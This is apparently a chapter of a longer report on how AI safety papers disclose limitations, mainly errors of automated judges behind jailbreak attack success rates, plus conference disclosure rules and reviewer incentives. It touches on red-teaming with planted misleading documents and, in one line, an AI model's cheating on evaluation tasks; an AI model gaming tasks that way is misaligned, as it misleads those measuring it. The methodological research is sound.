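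The appendix note by Andriushchenko and colleagues about judges misreading Claude 2.1's safe responses is more specific. It gives the source and direction of the error, but describes its size only as "frequently". It also implies which claim is affected, since the error makes Claude 2.1 look more vulnerable relative to other models. However, the note is far from the results readers would use to compare the models. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the rule-based judge and the GPT-4 judge both made this mistake, so comparing their verdicts would not have revealed it.

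*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) is unusually precise about which claims its evidence supports. The researchers compared their automated judge with one person's labels on 200 responses. They conclude that this supports using the judge for the two-way outcome they analyse, but not for the middle score on the benchmark's three-level scale. Most harm categories had too few labelled examples for reliable separate estimates. The researchers did not validate their second automated judge, and they caution that agreement between the two judges is not independent human validation. This statement, also in an appendix, does not give the direction or size of the remaining error, but it does let readers tell which results to rely on.

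### Getting the direction right

A statement can contain most of the five parts and still mislead. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which studies how language and references to time affect models' safety, compares its judge with human labels on 270 responses. It reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. The researchers conclude that their attack success rates are "conservative lower bounds" because the judge misses subtle harm.

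Those percentages are shares of all 270 responses (26 misses and 10 false alarms), not of the real successes and failures. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that the sample contained about 195 real successes and 75 real failures. The misses are therefore about 13% of the real successes, and the false alarms are about 13% of the real failures.

With equal false-positive and false-negative rates, the judge understates the ASR when the true rate is above 50% and overstates it when the true rate is below 50%. About 72% of the labelled responses were real successes, so the ASR was too low for the sample as a whole. But if the same error rates applied to a model with a true success rate of 20%, its expected ASR would be about 28%, which is not a lower bound.

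*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for language models that accept spoken requests. Lin and colleagues had people label 500 responses without knowing the judge's verdict, the model's identity or whether the defence was on. The judge had marked 43 safe responses as harmful and missed only 3 harmful ones. In all 43 false alarms, the model refused clearly and then added harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. Lin and colleagues conclude that their attack success rates are upper bounds and that the benefit of their defence is, if anything, "under-estimated".

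This would follow if the judge made the same errors with and without the defence, but the published counts combine the two conditions, as well as five models and several attacks. The combined false positive rate is 43 out of 314, or 13.7%. On one of the main tests, the attack success rate with the defence was 10.8%, so the judge's false positive rate on that test was probably lower than the combined rate.

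If most of the false alarms came from undefended responses, the defence would look better than it is. The ASR on the same test was 51.6% without the defence, so the measured reduction was about 41 percentage points. If the FPR was 20% without the defence and 2% with it, and the judge caught 98% of real successes in both conditions, the true ASR would fall from about 40% to 9%, a reduction of only 31 points. If most of the false alarms came from defended responses, Lin and colleagues would be right that they underestimated the benefit. They could settle the question by splitting their existing labels by condition.

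Changing judges partway through a comparison creates a similar problem. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied models that look up documents before answering, and planted misleading documents among the results. They report that in one family of models, the share of dangerous answers rises with model size, reaching 87% for the second-largest and 94% for the largest. Because of memory limits, they used a different judge for the largest model. They justify the switch in a footnote, saying that the two judges agree with people to a similar degree. But on the same 194 responses, the replacement marked 55% as dangerous and the usual judge 41%, compared with 15% in the human labels. The switch alone could account for the increase from 87% to 94%.

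In each of these three papers, the interpretation of the error favours the main finding, which is that models are vulnerable in one, that a defence works in another, and that danger grows with size in the third. Authors should check the arithmetic especially carefully when a limitation seems to strengthen their result.

### Where to put the statement

Readers often judge a medical trial by its abstract, and some have no access to the rest, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials. Smith and colleagues note that some biomedical venues require authors to state limitations in the abstract. For the same reason, an error that could overturn a claim in an AI safety paper's abstract belongs in that abstract. For example, readers of *A Coin Flip for Safety* needed to see in the abstract that a filter had selected the responses.

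However, adding a limitation to an abstract may not change what readers believe. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, a randomised trial from 2014, showed 300 medical trial authors one abstract each, with or without a standard limitations section. All the abstracts favoured the treatment. Average confidence in the results, on a scale from 0 to 10, differed by only 0.19 points between the groups (95% interval −0.37 to 0.74). The trial tested medical researchers and a separate section of caveats, so it does not show how AI researchers would respond to a narrowed claim. The result is still a reason to rewrite the claim itself, as in the invented abstract above, instead of leaving "halves" in place and adding a warning.

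Yu and colleagues attached a footnote to their abstract with the judges' error rates, and called their work "a qualitative diagnosis, not a precise measurement". This is much better than leaving the error rates in an appendix. But in the abstract itself they still claim to show that a common assumption is "fundamentally incorrect" and that "no universal prompt fix exists". Someone who read the abstract in a search engine or a list of papers might never see the footnote.

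One number in a results table is a very good example of how to report a limitation. Asking one model to reconcile contradictory documents appeared to raise its share of dangerous answers by 213%, from 18% to 57%. A footnote on that figure says the effect did not appear under human labels, which gave 6% before and 5% after, so readers who look up the number will see the warning beside it. By contrast, the main text repeatedly compares the models, but only an appendix reports that the two smaller judges ranked them very differently from people (a correlation of 0.26).

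A limitation that affects particular numbers belongs in the table's caption or footnote, because people copy tables into other papers and presentations. For example, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol should never appear without the rule for counting cheating. The results section should contain the measured error rates and the break-even calculation, so that readers can check them against the data. The closing section can hold the full five-part statement and the limits on how widely the findings apply. Labelling instructions and detailed counts can go in an appendix, but any error that could change the conclusion should also be mentioned in the main text.

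### Long lists and trivial admissions

One objection to asking for more disclosure is that readers can miss a serious problem in a long list. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, used a language model to extract limitations from 2,700 NeurIPS papers and found an average of six or seven per paper. Luo and Han's limitations section covers judge reliability after the scope of the attacks and defences, the choice of models, the choice of metrics and the method for selecting combinations.

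Authors can reduce this problem by starting with the limitations that could most easily overturn their claim. In the invented example, the FPR might also differ on defended responses. But even if it fell to zero, the true success rate with the defence would be 0.26 / 0.90, or about 0.29, which is still below 0.40. Since a change in the FPR alone could shrink the benefit but not eliminate it, the researchers can move that caveat to an appendix and use the space to discuss the TPR.

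Ranking limitations by their break-even values gives too much weight to those that authors can quantify. Luo and Han chose their attacks by testing them on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may have missed attacks that target specific defences. An attacker who knows which defences are in place could do much better than their results suggest, and we can't calculate how much better from judge error. In such cases authors can still name the affected claim and narrow it, for example to attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence. Luo and Han ask readers to keep the choice of attacks in mind, but claim "substantial safety" in their abstract without that restriction.

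Another objection is that authors can admit to trivial limitations to look candid. Al Azher and colleagues describe authors who present minor weaknesses while avoiding deeper flaws, to reduce the risk of rejection. Smith and colleagues cite Lingard and Watling, who found that some authors write limitations sections as confessions that beg reviewers for forgiveness, and others as dismissals that raise a problem only to play it down. They recommend reflection, in which authors consider how uncertainty and assumptions affect their work.

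The five-part form makes trivial admissions easier to recognise, because authors have to name the claim that each limitation affects. If no claim in the abstract or conclusion would change, the limitation probably doesn't deserve a prominent place. Authors can still leave out a flaw they would rather hide, and readers cannot detect the omission from the wording alone. Detailed counts offer some protection. Lin and colleagues drew a doubtful conclusion about the direction of their judge's error, but they also published the table that lets readers question it. Publishing the same counts separately for each model, with and without the defence, would let readers work out the direction.

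## What venues require and what authors disclose

Conference rules are one of the few outside pressures on authors to disclose flaws in their automated judges. Most rules that carry a penalty require authors to address limitations but let them choose which ones. The rules that deal with automated judges are mostly advice that reviewers can ignore.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. The checklist goes after the references and appendices and does not count towards the nine-page limit.

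NeurIPS acknowledges in its guidance for the item on limitations, reproduced in *paper information checklist*, that authors may fear rejection if they are completely honest. It warns that the outcome might be worse if reviewers found limitations that the paper did not acknowledge, and promises that reviewers will be told "to not penalize honesty concerning limitations".

The 2026 NeurIPS handbook tells reviewers twice that authors should, in general, be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. The second time is in the review form, under a question about whether the authors have adequately addressed the limitations of their work. Reviewers either answer "yes" or suggest improvements.

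But the same form gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject a borderline paper. An author who writes that people checked the judge on only one of five models has admitted to a limited evaluation. A reviewer could give credit for the admission and still lower the paper's score for the limitation, without clearly breaking either instruction.

NeurIPS requires authors to complete the checklist, but they do not have to disclose anything in it. They can answer that the paper has no limitations, and NeurIPS reminds reviewers that a "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. Reviewers may use the checklist when they write their reviews, but they do not have to read supplementary material, so they may never see a judge's error rates if the authors report them only there.

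The guidance also steers authors towards reporting conditions under which a system works badly. Its examples include a facial recognition algorithm that performs poorly in low light and a speech-to-text system that cannot handle technical jargon. Neither example is about a metric that inaccurately measures how well the system worked, which is the usual problem with an attack success rate (ASR). The review form has no separate question about whether anyone validated an automated judge, how many attempts an attack received, or whether the metric is a proxy.

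NeurIPS has a separate track for papers about evaluations and datasets, and its rules come closer to addressing these problems. *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) asks reviewers to consider the evaluative claims in every submission. For papers about metrics, reviewers also assess whether the proposed metric is valid. The guidelines group red-teaming with user studies under human-centred evaluation. The mandatory checks for that category cover ethical approval and fair pay for participants, but do not include validation of the judge.

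The track is much stricter about datasets. Authors who release one must supply a machine-readable description that includes its limitations and known biases. Software checks that the required fields are present, and reviewers report empty or placeholder text to the area chair, who may have the paper desk-rejected (rejected without a full review). A paper that omits its judge's error rates faces no comparable penalty.

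### ACL Rolling Review and ICML

ACL Rolling Review handles submissions to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing. It requires papers to include a section titled "Limitations". Chairs look for obvious problems before they assign reviewers. Each reviewer then fills in a list of possible grounds for desk rejection, which includes a missing Limitations section.

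ACL Rolling Review does not count the limitations section towards its page limit, which is eight pages for long papers and four for short ones. The NeurIPS evaluations track does count it towards the nine-page limit, so a longer limitations section leaves less space for results.

ACL Rolling Review also requires authors to complete a responsible research checklist, based largely on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021. Since December 2024, flagrant misuse of the checklist has been grounds for desk rejection. The example given to reviewers is authors who answer "yes" to every question, even those that do not apply to their work.

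ACL Rolling Review gives authors who disclose limitations more concrete protection than NeurIPS does. It tells reviewers not to copy these into their list of weaknesses, and a reviewer who believes that an acknowledged limitation invalidates the work has to argue for it. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report common faults in reviews, and area chairs take those reports into account. Reviewers should also not treat a missing experiment as a reason to reject unless the paper's claim depends on it. This favours authors who narrow their claims, since those who claim only to have broken one model do not need results on five.

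The reviewer guidelines also list common problems in papers, several of which match the problems with attack success rates.

| Problem with an ASR | What reviewers should look for |
|---|---|
| Unreliable judge | A language model used as an evaluator without enough validation "in this context" |
| Unstated number of attempts | The best results from an unknown number of trials, including rounds of prompt tuning |
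| Weak baseline | Baselines too poorly tuned for a fair comparison |
| Unrepresentative requests | A sample that does not represent the population the claim is about |
| Proxy measure | A benchmark score presented as proof of a broader ability that nobody has validated |
| Missing success criterion | Key terms that are vague or undefined |

The words "in this context" suggest that validation from another study is not enough. Under the guidelines, authors should also state important assumptions and limitations in the abstract and introduction. They cannot count on defending a doubtful method by citing earlier papers that used it, since reviewers may object that the precedent was unsound.

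Reviewers weigh these problems case by case and may accept something on the list if the authors justify it. The advice on attempts applies when the number of trials is unknown. It doesn't cover the comparison between one response and the best of 392, because anyone could work out those numbers from the papers, so a reviewer would have to object to it as an unfair baseline. A paper with no Limitations section can be rejected without review, but if a paper has that section and uses an unvalidated judge, the problem is caught only if a reviewer notices it.

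ICML modelled its rules on the NeurIPS checklist too. Its *2024 Paper Guidelines* (2024) told authors to check their paper against each part of the guidelines and said that reviewers would consider them as one factor in their evaluation.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

Evertz and colleagues counted how often authors disclose problems of this kind. They searched the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of four security conferences and four software engineering conferences, manually reviewed more than 1,000 candidate papers, and kept the 72 whose main contribution depended on a large language model. Of these, 38 are about the security or safety of the models themselves, and most of the others use models to find or repair software faults.

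They looked for nine pitfalls. Two readers assessed each paper independently, then discussed their differences, and a larger group settled the remaining cases. Readers could mark a pitfall as present throughout the paper, present in part, or likely. "Likely" meant that they had good reason to suspect the pitfall but no explicit evidence, for example because the test data had been public before the developers trained the model. They also recorded whether the paper discussed each pitfall they found.

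| Pitfall | Papers affected | Of these, only "likely" | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version not identifiable | 62 | none reported | 0 |
| Test data may have been in the training data | 47 | 27 | 10 |
| Findings extended to untested models | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| Input cut to fit the model's limit | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Same or inadequate prompt for every model | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Model relies on irrelevant features | 22 | 17 | 2 |
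| Unchecked training data from the internet | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Labels from a language model, not validated | 15 | 1 | 9 |
| Training on text written by models | 10 | none reported | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the readers found. (Evertz and colleagues call the third one the "proxy/surrogate fallacy", but they mean that one model stands in for another. It has nothing to do with proxy measures such as refusal.)

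Evertz and colleagues report that unvalidated labels were fully present in "15.3% (8)" of the 72 papers, but 8 of 72 is 11.1%, and 15.3% would be 11 papers. The count is almost certainly the correct figure. The paper's pitfall rates for each research topic imply 134 fully present pitfalls in total, and the counts for the nine pitfalls add up to 134 only if this one is 8.

The 15.7% also depends on which pitfalls are counted. The abstract describes it as a share of the pitfalls "present", but the total includes 74 that were only likely. By the published counts, authors discussed just one of those, which is hardly surprising when even outside readers could only suspect a problem. Without the likely cases, the rate rises to about 22%.

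### Why authors discuss judges more than versions

Authors discussed unvalidated labels in 9 of 15 cases and unidentified model versions in none of 62. The 15 cases include papers that used a language model as a judge and papers that used one to label data for other purposes. If the 15 cases were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the 60% rate would be 36% to 80%. The rate is therefore uncertain, but the difference from 0 of 62 is far too large to be due to chance.

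Evertz and colleagues read the zero as a sign that few researchers know about the problem. That is plausible, but the two rates also differ because one problem takes much less work to fix. Naming the exact version of a model takes one line. Authors who realise that it matters will add the line, which removes their paper from the count, and hardly anyone would disclose the omission instead. Checking a judge against human labels can take weeks, so authors who know they should have done it have a reason to admit that they did not.

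A required field for the model version would probably fix most omissions, because authors have the information and seem to have no motive to withhold it. Authors would often have to answer "not measured" if venues also required a judge's error rates, but that would still be more useful to readers than no mention of the rates.

The readers also recorded only whether a paper discussed the pitfall, not how well, so the 9 of 15 may include papers that said little more than "automated judges may be imperfect". The count leaves out every paper whose authors validated their labels, since those papers did not have the pitfall. We therefore can't use it to work out what share of the papers that used automated judges had checked them.

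### What the survey cannot show

The survey does not test the rules at NeurIPS, ICML or ACL Rolling Review, because none of its 72 papers appeared at their conferences. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether a checklist changes what authors disclose. That would require comparing papers from before and after a checklist was introduced, or from venues with and without one.

The evidence is also dated. The papers are from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker, and ACL Rolling Review began to threaten desk rejection for misused checklists only in December 2024. Disclosure may have improved since then, because researchers have published many more studies of unreliable judges, or worsened if authors now rely more heavily on automated judges.

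The readers' verdicts involved judgement. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, averaged 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Evertz and colleagues call this "solid", though it counts as moderate on a widely used scale. Only 25 of the 648 verdicts had to go to the larger group, so the readers settled nearly all their differences in pairs. To avoid harming reputations, Evertz and colleagues do not reveal which pitfalls they found in which papers, so nobody else can check whether a particular verdict was fair.

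The survey also doesn't show why authors didn't discuss the pitfalls. Evertz and colleagues take the low rate of discussion to suggest that most pitfalls go unrecognised, but some authors may have recognised a pitfall and decided not to mention it.

The nine pitfalls omit several of the problems that matter most for an ASR, such as unequal numbers of attempts or a missing success criterion. Wan and colleagues fill part of that gap by reporting that 30% of the red-teaming papers they reviewed did not define harmfulness.

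### Limitations in accepted NeurIPS papers

In a small study for a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Analysis of results in the ML research field*, Predoi (2026) tested how well a language model could extract limitations from 78 accepted NeurIPS papers. To score the model, a team of people read the papers and marked the limitations. They found a dedicated limitations section in 48 papers. NeurIPS had accepted the other 30 without one, which would have put them at risk of desk rejection at an ACL conference.

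The 30 papers without a dedicated limitations section could still state limitations elsewhere, but the annotators found only 17 across all of them, so at least 13 papers, a sixth of the whole sample, had none. In papers with a section, they found between two and three per paper. Having a section may lead authors to write more, or authors with more to disclose may be more likely to include one.

The thesis does not explain how the 78 papers were chosen, and its annotators used a strict definition of a limitation that excluded plans for future work. Al Azher and colleagues, whose language model found six or seven limitations per NeurIPS paper, may have used a looser definition. Their model may also have overcounted. Predoi's model extracted 174 statements where people had marked 137, often because it mistook future work for a limitation. Counts of disclosed limitations, like attack success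 rates, are unreliable when they come from an unvalidated model.

In Predoi's results, the model identified every paper with a limitations section and made no false identifications. When it had to find limitations in papers without one, it missed 5 of the 17 and added 5 that the annotators had not marked. Software can reliably confirm that a heading exists, but deciding whether the text below it addresses the right problem is much harder. A rule that only requires the section is therefore easy to enforce, but authors can satisfy it with generalities.

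### The comparison with medicine

Medical journals have asked authors to discuss limitations for much longer, and many authors still do not. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* compared the submitted and published reports of 446 randomised trials that appeared in 28 journals in 2015. The researchers used software to find sentences where the trial authors acknowledged a limitation.

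Of the 446 submitted manuscripts, 202 (45%) contained no such sentence. By publication, 63 of those had gained at least one and 8 other papers had lost all of theirs, which left 147 papers (33%) with none. Ter Riet and colleagues (2013) had earlier counted by hand and found none in 27% of biomedical articles. The percentages may differ because the software missed some sentences that a person would have recognised, or because the two samples differed.

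These percentages aren't comparable to the 15.7% from security research, because the medical researchers counted papers that acknowledged no limitations at all, whereas Evertz and colleagues counted specific problems that papers did not mention. They would count a failure to discuss the model version even in a security paper with two pages on other limitations.

The medical study is more useful as evidence of what review can do. The average number of limitation sentences rose from 2.48 to 3.87 between submission and publication, and the largest increases were in papers that had started with few or none. The use of hedges such as "may" and "suggest" barely changed. Reviewers and editors seem to have got authors to add limitations without making their language more cautious overall. (In the two papers that the researchers read closely, reviewers had asked for some claims to be toned down and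 others to be less speculative, so opposite changes may have cancelled out.)

Conferences have less opportunity than medical journals to get limitations added before acceptance. Authors at medical journals revise their manuscripts in response to reviews, and the editor sees the revision before accepting it. At NeurIPS, authors cannot submit a revised paper during the response period. They can promise to add a limitation, and NeurIPS expects them to update accepted papers in response to the reviews, but it decides whether to accept a paper before seeing the update.

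Evidence from medicine also suggests that researchers sometimes know of weaknesses they do not report. Horton (2002) surveyed contributors to ten papers in *The Lancet* and found that, when asked directly, they often admitted important weaknesses that they had left out of the published article. Ten papers in one journal are a small sample, but the result suggests that asking researchers directly about weaknesses can reveal some that they would not report if simply invited to discuss limitations.

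### Do general rules lead to specific disclosures?

General rules probably increase the number of papers that state some limitation, especially if a missing section can lead to rejection. There is much less reason to think they lead authors to disclose the most important limitation. Authors can satisfy a requirement to discuss limitations by saying that they left some models untested, which damages the paper less than disclosing that their judge misses half of the real successes.

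The limitations passage in *A Coin Flip for Safety* omits the filter, and the one in Luo and Han's paper omits the direction and size of the judge's error. Both would satisfy such a requirement. These examples were chosen because they were informative, so they can't establish how common the pattern is, but they show that a paper can comply with a general rule and still leave out what readers need.

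Evertz and colleagues recommend that authors disclose any use of a language model as a judge, check its labels by hand on a statistically meaningful sample, and report how often the human annotators agreed. A venue could turn this into required fields, as NeurIPS has done for datasets. The fields might include the judge's true and false positive rates on the study's own responses, the number of labels used to calculate those rates, the number of attempts per request for each attack and baseline, and the exact model version. Authors would then have to give a specific value or state that it was not measured, instead of making a general remark.

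Required fields have drawbacks. They add work for authors whose papers contain no ASR, unless the form lets them skip the questions. Some authors will answer carelessly, as some did at ACL Rolling Review by ticking "yes" to everything. Evertz and colleagues say that their guidelines are not meant as a fixed checklist, and would prefer researchers to consider the pitfalls when they design a study. By the time authors fill in a form, it is usually too late to collect human labels.

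Software could catch some careless answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS 2024 trial of a language model that helped authors check their checklist responses. However, Predoi cites field trials in which authors could get such assistants to approve a response without correcting the paper. Reviewers can verify a number more easily than a justification because they can compare it with the table it came from.

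Disclosure fields would help least with proxy measures. Authors can report how often a judge confuses refusal with compliance, but they cannot quantify how well refusal measures safety. A reviewer would still have to read the paper's claims and object to any that go further than the proxy supports.

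## How human reviewers treat stated limitations

Conference rules mostly let authors choose which limitations to disclose, so their choices depend heavily on how they expect reviewers to react. Many machine-learning researchers expect to be penalised for disclosing limitations, but there is little evidence on whether they are right. The closest experiments tested medical researchers and members of the public, and the large studies of conference reviews show only correlations.

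### What authors expect

For *REAL ML*, Smith and colleagues interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers, chosen from 100 people who had answered a call on social media. All had written and reviewed papers in the field. Each brought one of their own papers and spent about 50 minutes discussing its limitations and trying a draft of a tool for finding more. Smith and colleagues then interviewed six researchers with expertise in neighbouring subjects such as psychology and research ethics. Finally, they asked four more machine-learning researchers to use a nearly finished version of the tool on papers they were about to submit.

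More than half of the participants mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations would lead to rejection. One participant, who saw a risk in listing too few limitations as well as too many, tried to disclose only a few, even when aware of others, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another usually stopped at three or four. Two said their advisers had told them they listed too many. Several had played down or left out limits on how widely their results applied, because they thought reviewers valued general results more.

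The interviews are good evidence that fear of reviewers changes what some authors write. They are weaker evidence of how common the fear is, since the participants were volunteers and "more than half" refers to people who brought up the subject, not answers to a survey question. They can't show whether reviewers penalise disclosure. But the researchers in the main interviews had reviewed papers themselves, so unfamiliarity with reviewing can't fully explain their fear.

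Authors in other fields have similar worries. Smith and colleagues cite Puhan and colleagues (2012), who wrote that biomedical researchers perceive a "transparency threshold" beyond which further disclosure reduces the chance of acceptance. *A Community's Perspective on the Status and Future of Peer Review* (2017), a survey of software engineering researchers, asked authors about their worst experience with peer review. In one of the 123 answers, a respondent complained that reviewers "pick on" honestly stated limitations that they often would not have noticed otherwise. If that is right, honest authors do worse than authors who say nothing, but this is one person's impression, and authors rarely find out what a reviewer would have missed.

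### The REAL ML tool

The tool that Smith and colleagues built is a set of exercises with a worksheet. Authors start by thinking about where limitations could have come from, such as a lack of time, a failed experiment or a decision about which metric to use. They then list the limitations of their paper with the help of seven common types:

- fidelity (how well the study matches the real problem)
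- generalizability
- robustness
- reproducibility
- resource requirements
- tensions between values, such as accuracy and interpretability
- vulnerability to mistakes and misuse

An attack success rate (ASR) that changes when researchers switch to another reasonable judge would be a robustness problem, and using refusal as a stand-in for safety would be a fidelity problem.

For each limitation, authors spend at least ten minutes considering what they could have done differently and what reviewers, other researchers, and people who use or are affected by the resulting systems need to know. They then draft the text. The process takes nearly two hours, or longer. Smith and colleagues put the sources of limitations before the types because participants who saw the types first stuck too closely to the examples.

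All four people who tested the tool on their own agreed that they felt better prepared to write about the limitations of their research with it than without it. They worked at the researchers' institutions or were close collaborators, and there was no comparison group. The study did not test how reviewers responded to the resulting limitations sections. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the tool.

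The tool can help authors work out which limitations to disclose, but it does little for those who are afraid to disclose them. To them, it mainly repeats NeurIPS's warning about limitations that reviewers discover for themselves. Participants suggested giving reviewers a version of the tool too, so that they would judge limitations more consistently.

### When disclosure pays

Suppose that authors know about a flaw and care only about getting their paper accepted. Let *d* be the drop in the chance of acceptance if they disclose the flaw. Let *q* be the chance that reviewers discover it if the authors say nothing, and *c* the drop in the chance of acceptance if they do. Disclosure pays if

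*d* < *q* × *c*.

For example, suppose that nobody checked a paper's judge on one of its five models. Disclosing this would lower the paper's chance of acceptance by 6 percentage points, and being caught hiding it would lower that chance by 30. (These numbers are invented.) If reviewers have a 40% chance of noticing the flaw, hiding it loses 12 points on average, so the authors should disclose it. If reviewers have only a 10% chance of noticing, hiding it loses 3 points on average, half as much as disclosing it. The break-even chance of discovery is *d* / *c* = 6/30, or 20%.

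Only one reviewer has to notice the flaw, because reviewers discuss the paper with each other. If each of four reviewers has an independent 10% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A 5% to 6% chance per reviewer would reach the break-even point. Disclosure can therefore be worthwhile even if most reviewers would miss the flaw, although real reviewers may share blind spots, which would lower *q*.

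Authors often have the least incentive to disclose the most serious flaws, so those who followed their incentives would admit small problems and hide large ones. Admitting that a judge misses half of the real successes might hurt a paper almost as much as having a reviewer discover it. If a paper loses 40 points for disclosing such a flaw and 50 if a reviewer discovers it, disclosure is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 80%. For a minor flaw that loses 1 point if disclosed and 10 if discovered, a chance above 10% is enough.

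The inequality also shows how reviewers could punish authors for disclosing too few limitations or too many. Authors who disclose too few risk the penalty *c* for each flaw that reviewers find, while those who disclose a lot incur *d* repeatedly.

This model describes authors' incentives, not what they should do. It leaves out the harm to readers who believe a false claim, and the damage to authors' reputations if someone finds the flaw after publication. Authors also have other options, such as narrowing the claim or fixing the flaw. In the earlier example of the jailbreak defence, 200 human labels would have removed the need for the caveat. If reviewers reward honesty, *d* is negative and disclosure is always in the author's interest.

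### How venues can change the incentives

The NeurIPS promise that reviewers will not penalise honesty about limitations is meant to lower *d*. ACL, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, made a similar request to its reviewers in 2023, explaining that later researchers need the information and that rewarding only the positive aspects of research contributes to hype. Both the promise and the request are hard to enforce.

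Requiring a limitations section may also lower *d*, because a paper no longer stands out for having one. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,944 papers accepted at ACL and EMNLP, another large language-processing conference, after the section became mandatory. Only 95 lacked one, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. The study covers only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers penalised authors for the limitations they disclosed.

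A specific question, such as one about the judge's error rates, would be more effective than a compulsory section. Reviewers would know where to look, which would raise *q*. It would also raise *c*, because authors who wanted to hide the problem would have to answer falsely instead of staying silent. This works only if reviewers use the answers. NeurIPS required a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that only 34% of respondents found the answers useful for evaluating the submission.

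Better reviewers would find more concealed flaws, which would also raise *q*. They could raise or lower *d*, because an expert can recognise when a minor limitation is harmless and when a serious one undermines the main result. Since May 2025, ACL Rolling Review has been able to bar "highly irresponsible" reviewers from submitting their own work in the next cycle. Its examples include extremely terse reviews and reviews written by a language model, but not unfair treatment of limitations. The policy may therefore do more to raise *q* than to lower *d*.

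Reviewers already raise many problems. *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract limitations from conference papers and their public reviews. The model extracted an average of eight per paper from the authors' own text and ten from the reviews. These averages don't show how many of the reviewers' points the authors had already disclosed, so they can't be used to estimate *q*.

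Making reviews public has mixed effects. Reviewers at a rejected paper's next venue can read about a flaw that its authors tried to hide, which raises *c*. But they can also read criticism of a flaw that the authors disclosed, which raises *d*. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a survey in which machine-learning researchers ranked five possible effects of releasing rejected papers and their reviews. About 42% said the most important was "resubmission bias", the risk that an earlier rejection would count against a paper at its next venue. The list also included the possibility that reviewers would feel less comfortable expressing criticism, which would lower *q*.

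### The same abstract with and without limitations

The best way to measure *d* would be to show reviewers the same paper with and without a stated limitation. No one seems to have published such an experiment with machine-learning reviewers. The closest is the medical trial described earlier, *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, which found no detectable effect on readers' confidence.

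The limitations that the researchers added to each abstract typically totalled 27 words. Readers rated the abstracts with limitations about 0.4 points higher for rigour, although the 95% interval runs from 0.2 points lower to 1.0 higher. These ratings show no sign that readers take stated limitations as evidence of poor work.

However, the readers were clinicians who were not acting as reviewers or choosing which papers to publish, and nearly half had never reviewed a systematic review for a journal. A small penalty is also possible, since the trial's interval includes a drop in confidence of up to 0.74 points.

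Even a penalty too small for the medical trial to detect could decide whether a conference accepts a borderline paper. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) studied submissions to ICLR, which rates papers from 1 to 10. Among the 2025 papers whose average rating rose after the rebuttal, the average increase was 0.76 points. ICLR accepted 56% of these papers, compared with 8% of those whose rating stayed the same. However, ICLR's rating scale differs from the trial's, and the papers whose ratings rose had also started with higher ones.

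The trial's designers calculated that they needed 266 participants to detect a difference of one point. The required number rises with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting half a point would take about 1,060.

### What changes between submission and publication

Researchers can also study which limitations reviewers get authors to add. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, the study of 446 medical trials discussed earlier, found that many papers reported more limitations at publication than at submission. If reviewers or editors prompted the additions, *q* is far from negligible.

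But this doesn't show that authors should disclose limitations from the start. Every paper in the study was eventually published, including those whose authors had to add limitations. These authors may have faced nothing worse than a request to write another paragraph. If this is typical, *c* is small, and authors lose little by waiting for reviewers to ask. Leaving out a limitation may be riskier at conferences such as NeurIPS, which decide before seeing a revision.

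The study also leaves out every manuscript that the journals rejected. If reviewers rejected most papers that admitted a serious flaw and asked for more discussion of minor flaws in the rest, the published papers would still show an increase in stated limitations. The researchers suggest comparing accepted and rejected manuscripts to find out whether acknowledging limitations affects acceptance.

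The study also cannot establish whether the authors added the limitations to satisfy reviewers, as Sven Hug, who studies research evaluation at the University of Zurich, pointed out to Chemistry World. Some may have thought of new limitations while revising.

### Two review records

All the journals in the study used open peer review, so the researchers could read the reviews. They examined the two papers whose use of hedges in the discussion section had changed most. Both are medical papers, and they show how a reviewer's objection can change a claim, though two extreme cases can't show what usually happens.

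One paper reported "no evidence" that completing a standard informed consent procedure had a particular effect. A reviewer asked for more discussion of what the researchers could have done differently, such as checking whether participants had read the information sheet. The authors agreed and added that they could not tell who had read it, so some participants might not have been fully exposed to the procedure. They also changed "no evidence" to "no strong evidence". Unlike that change in wording, the added limitation explains why the study could have missed a real effect.

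The other paper was about a treatment for heart attack patients. The authors wrote in their manuscript that it "appears to be an effective adjunct" to standard care, regardless of most risk factors. A reviewer objected that the confidence interval reached zero, so the result was only borderline statistically significant. The authors dropped the statement and acknowledged that the study was exploratory and had limited statistical power. In the published version, they said only that they had found no risk factors that significantly changed the treatment's effect.

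The software scored the second paper as much less hedged after review (4.30, down from 6.85), even though its claim had become weaker. The authors had removed the word "appears" along with the claim it softened. Counting hedges can therefore give the wrong impression of whether reviewers made authors more careful.

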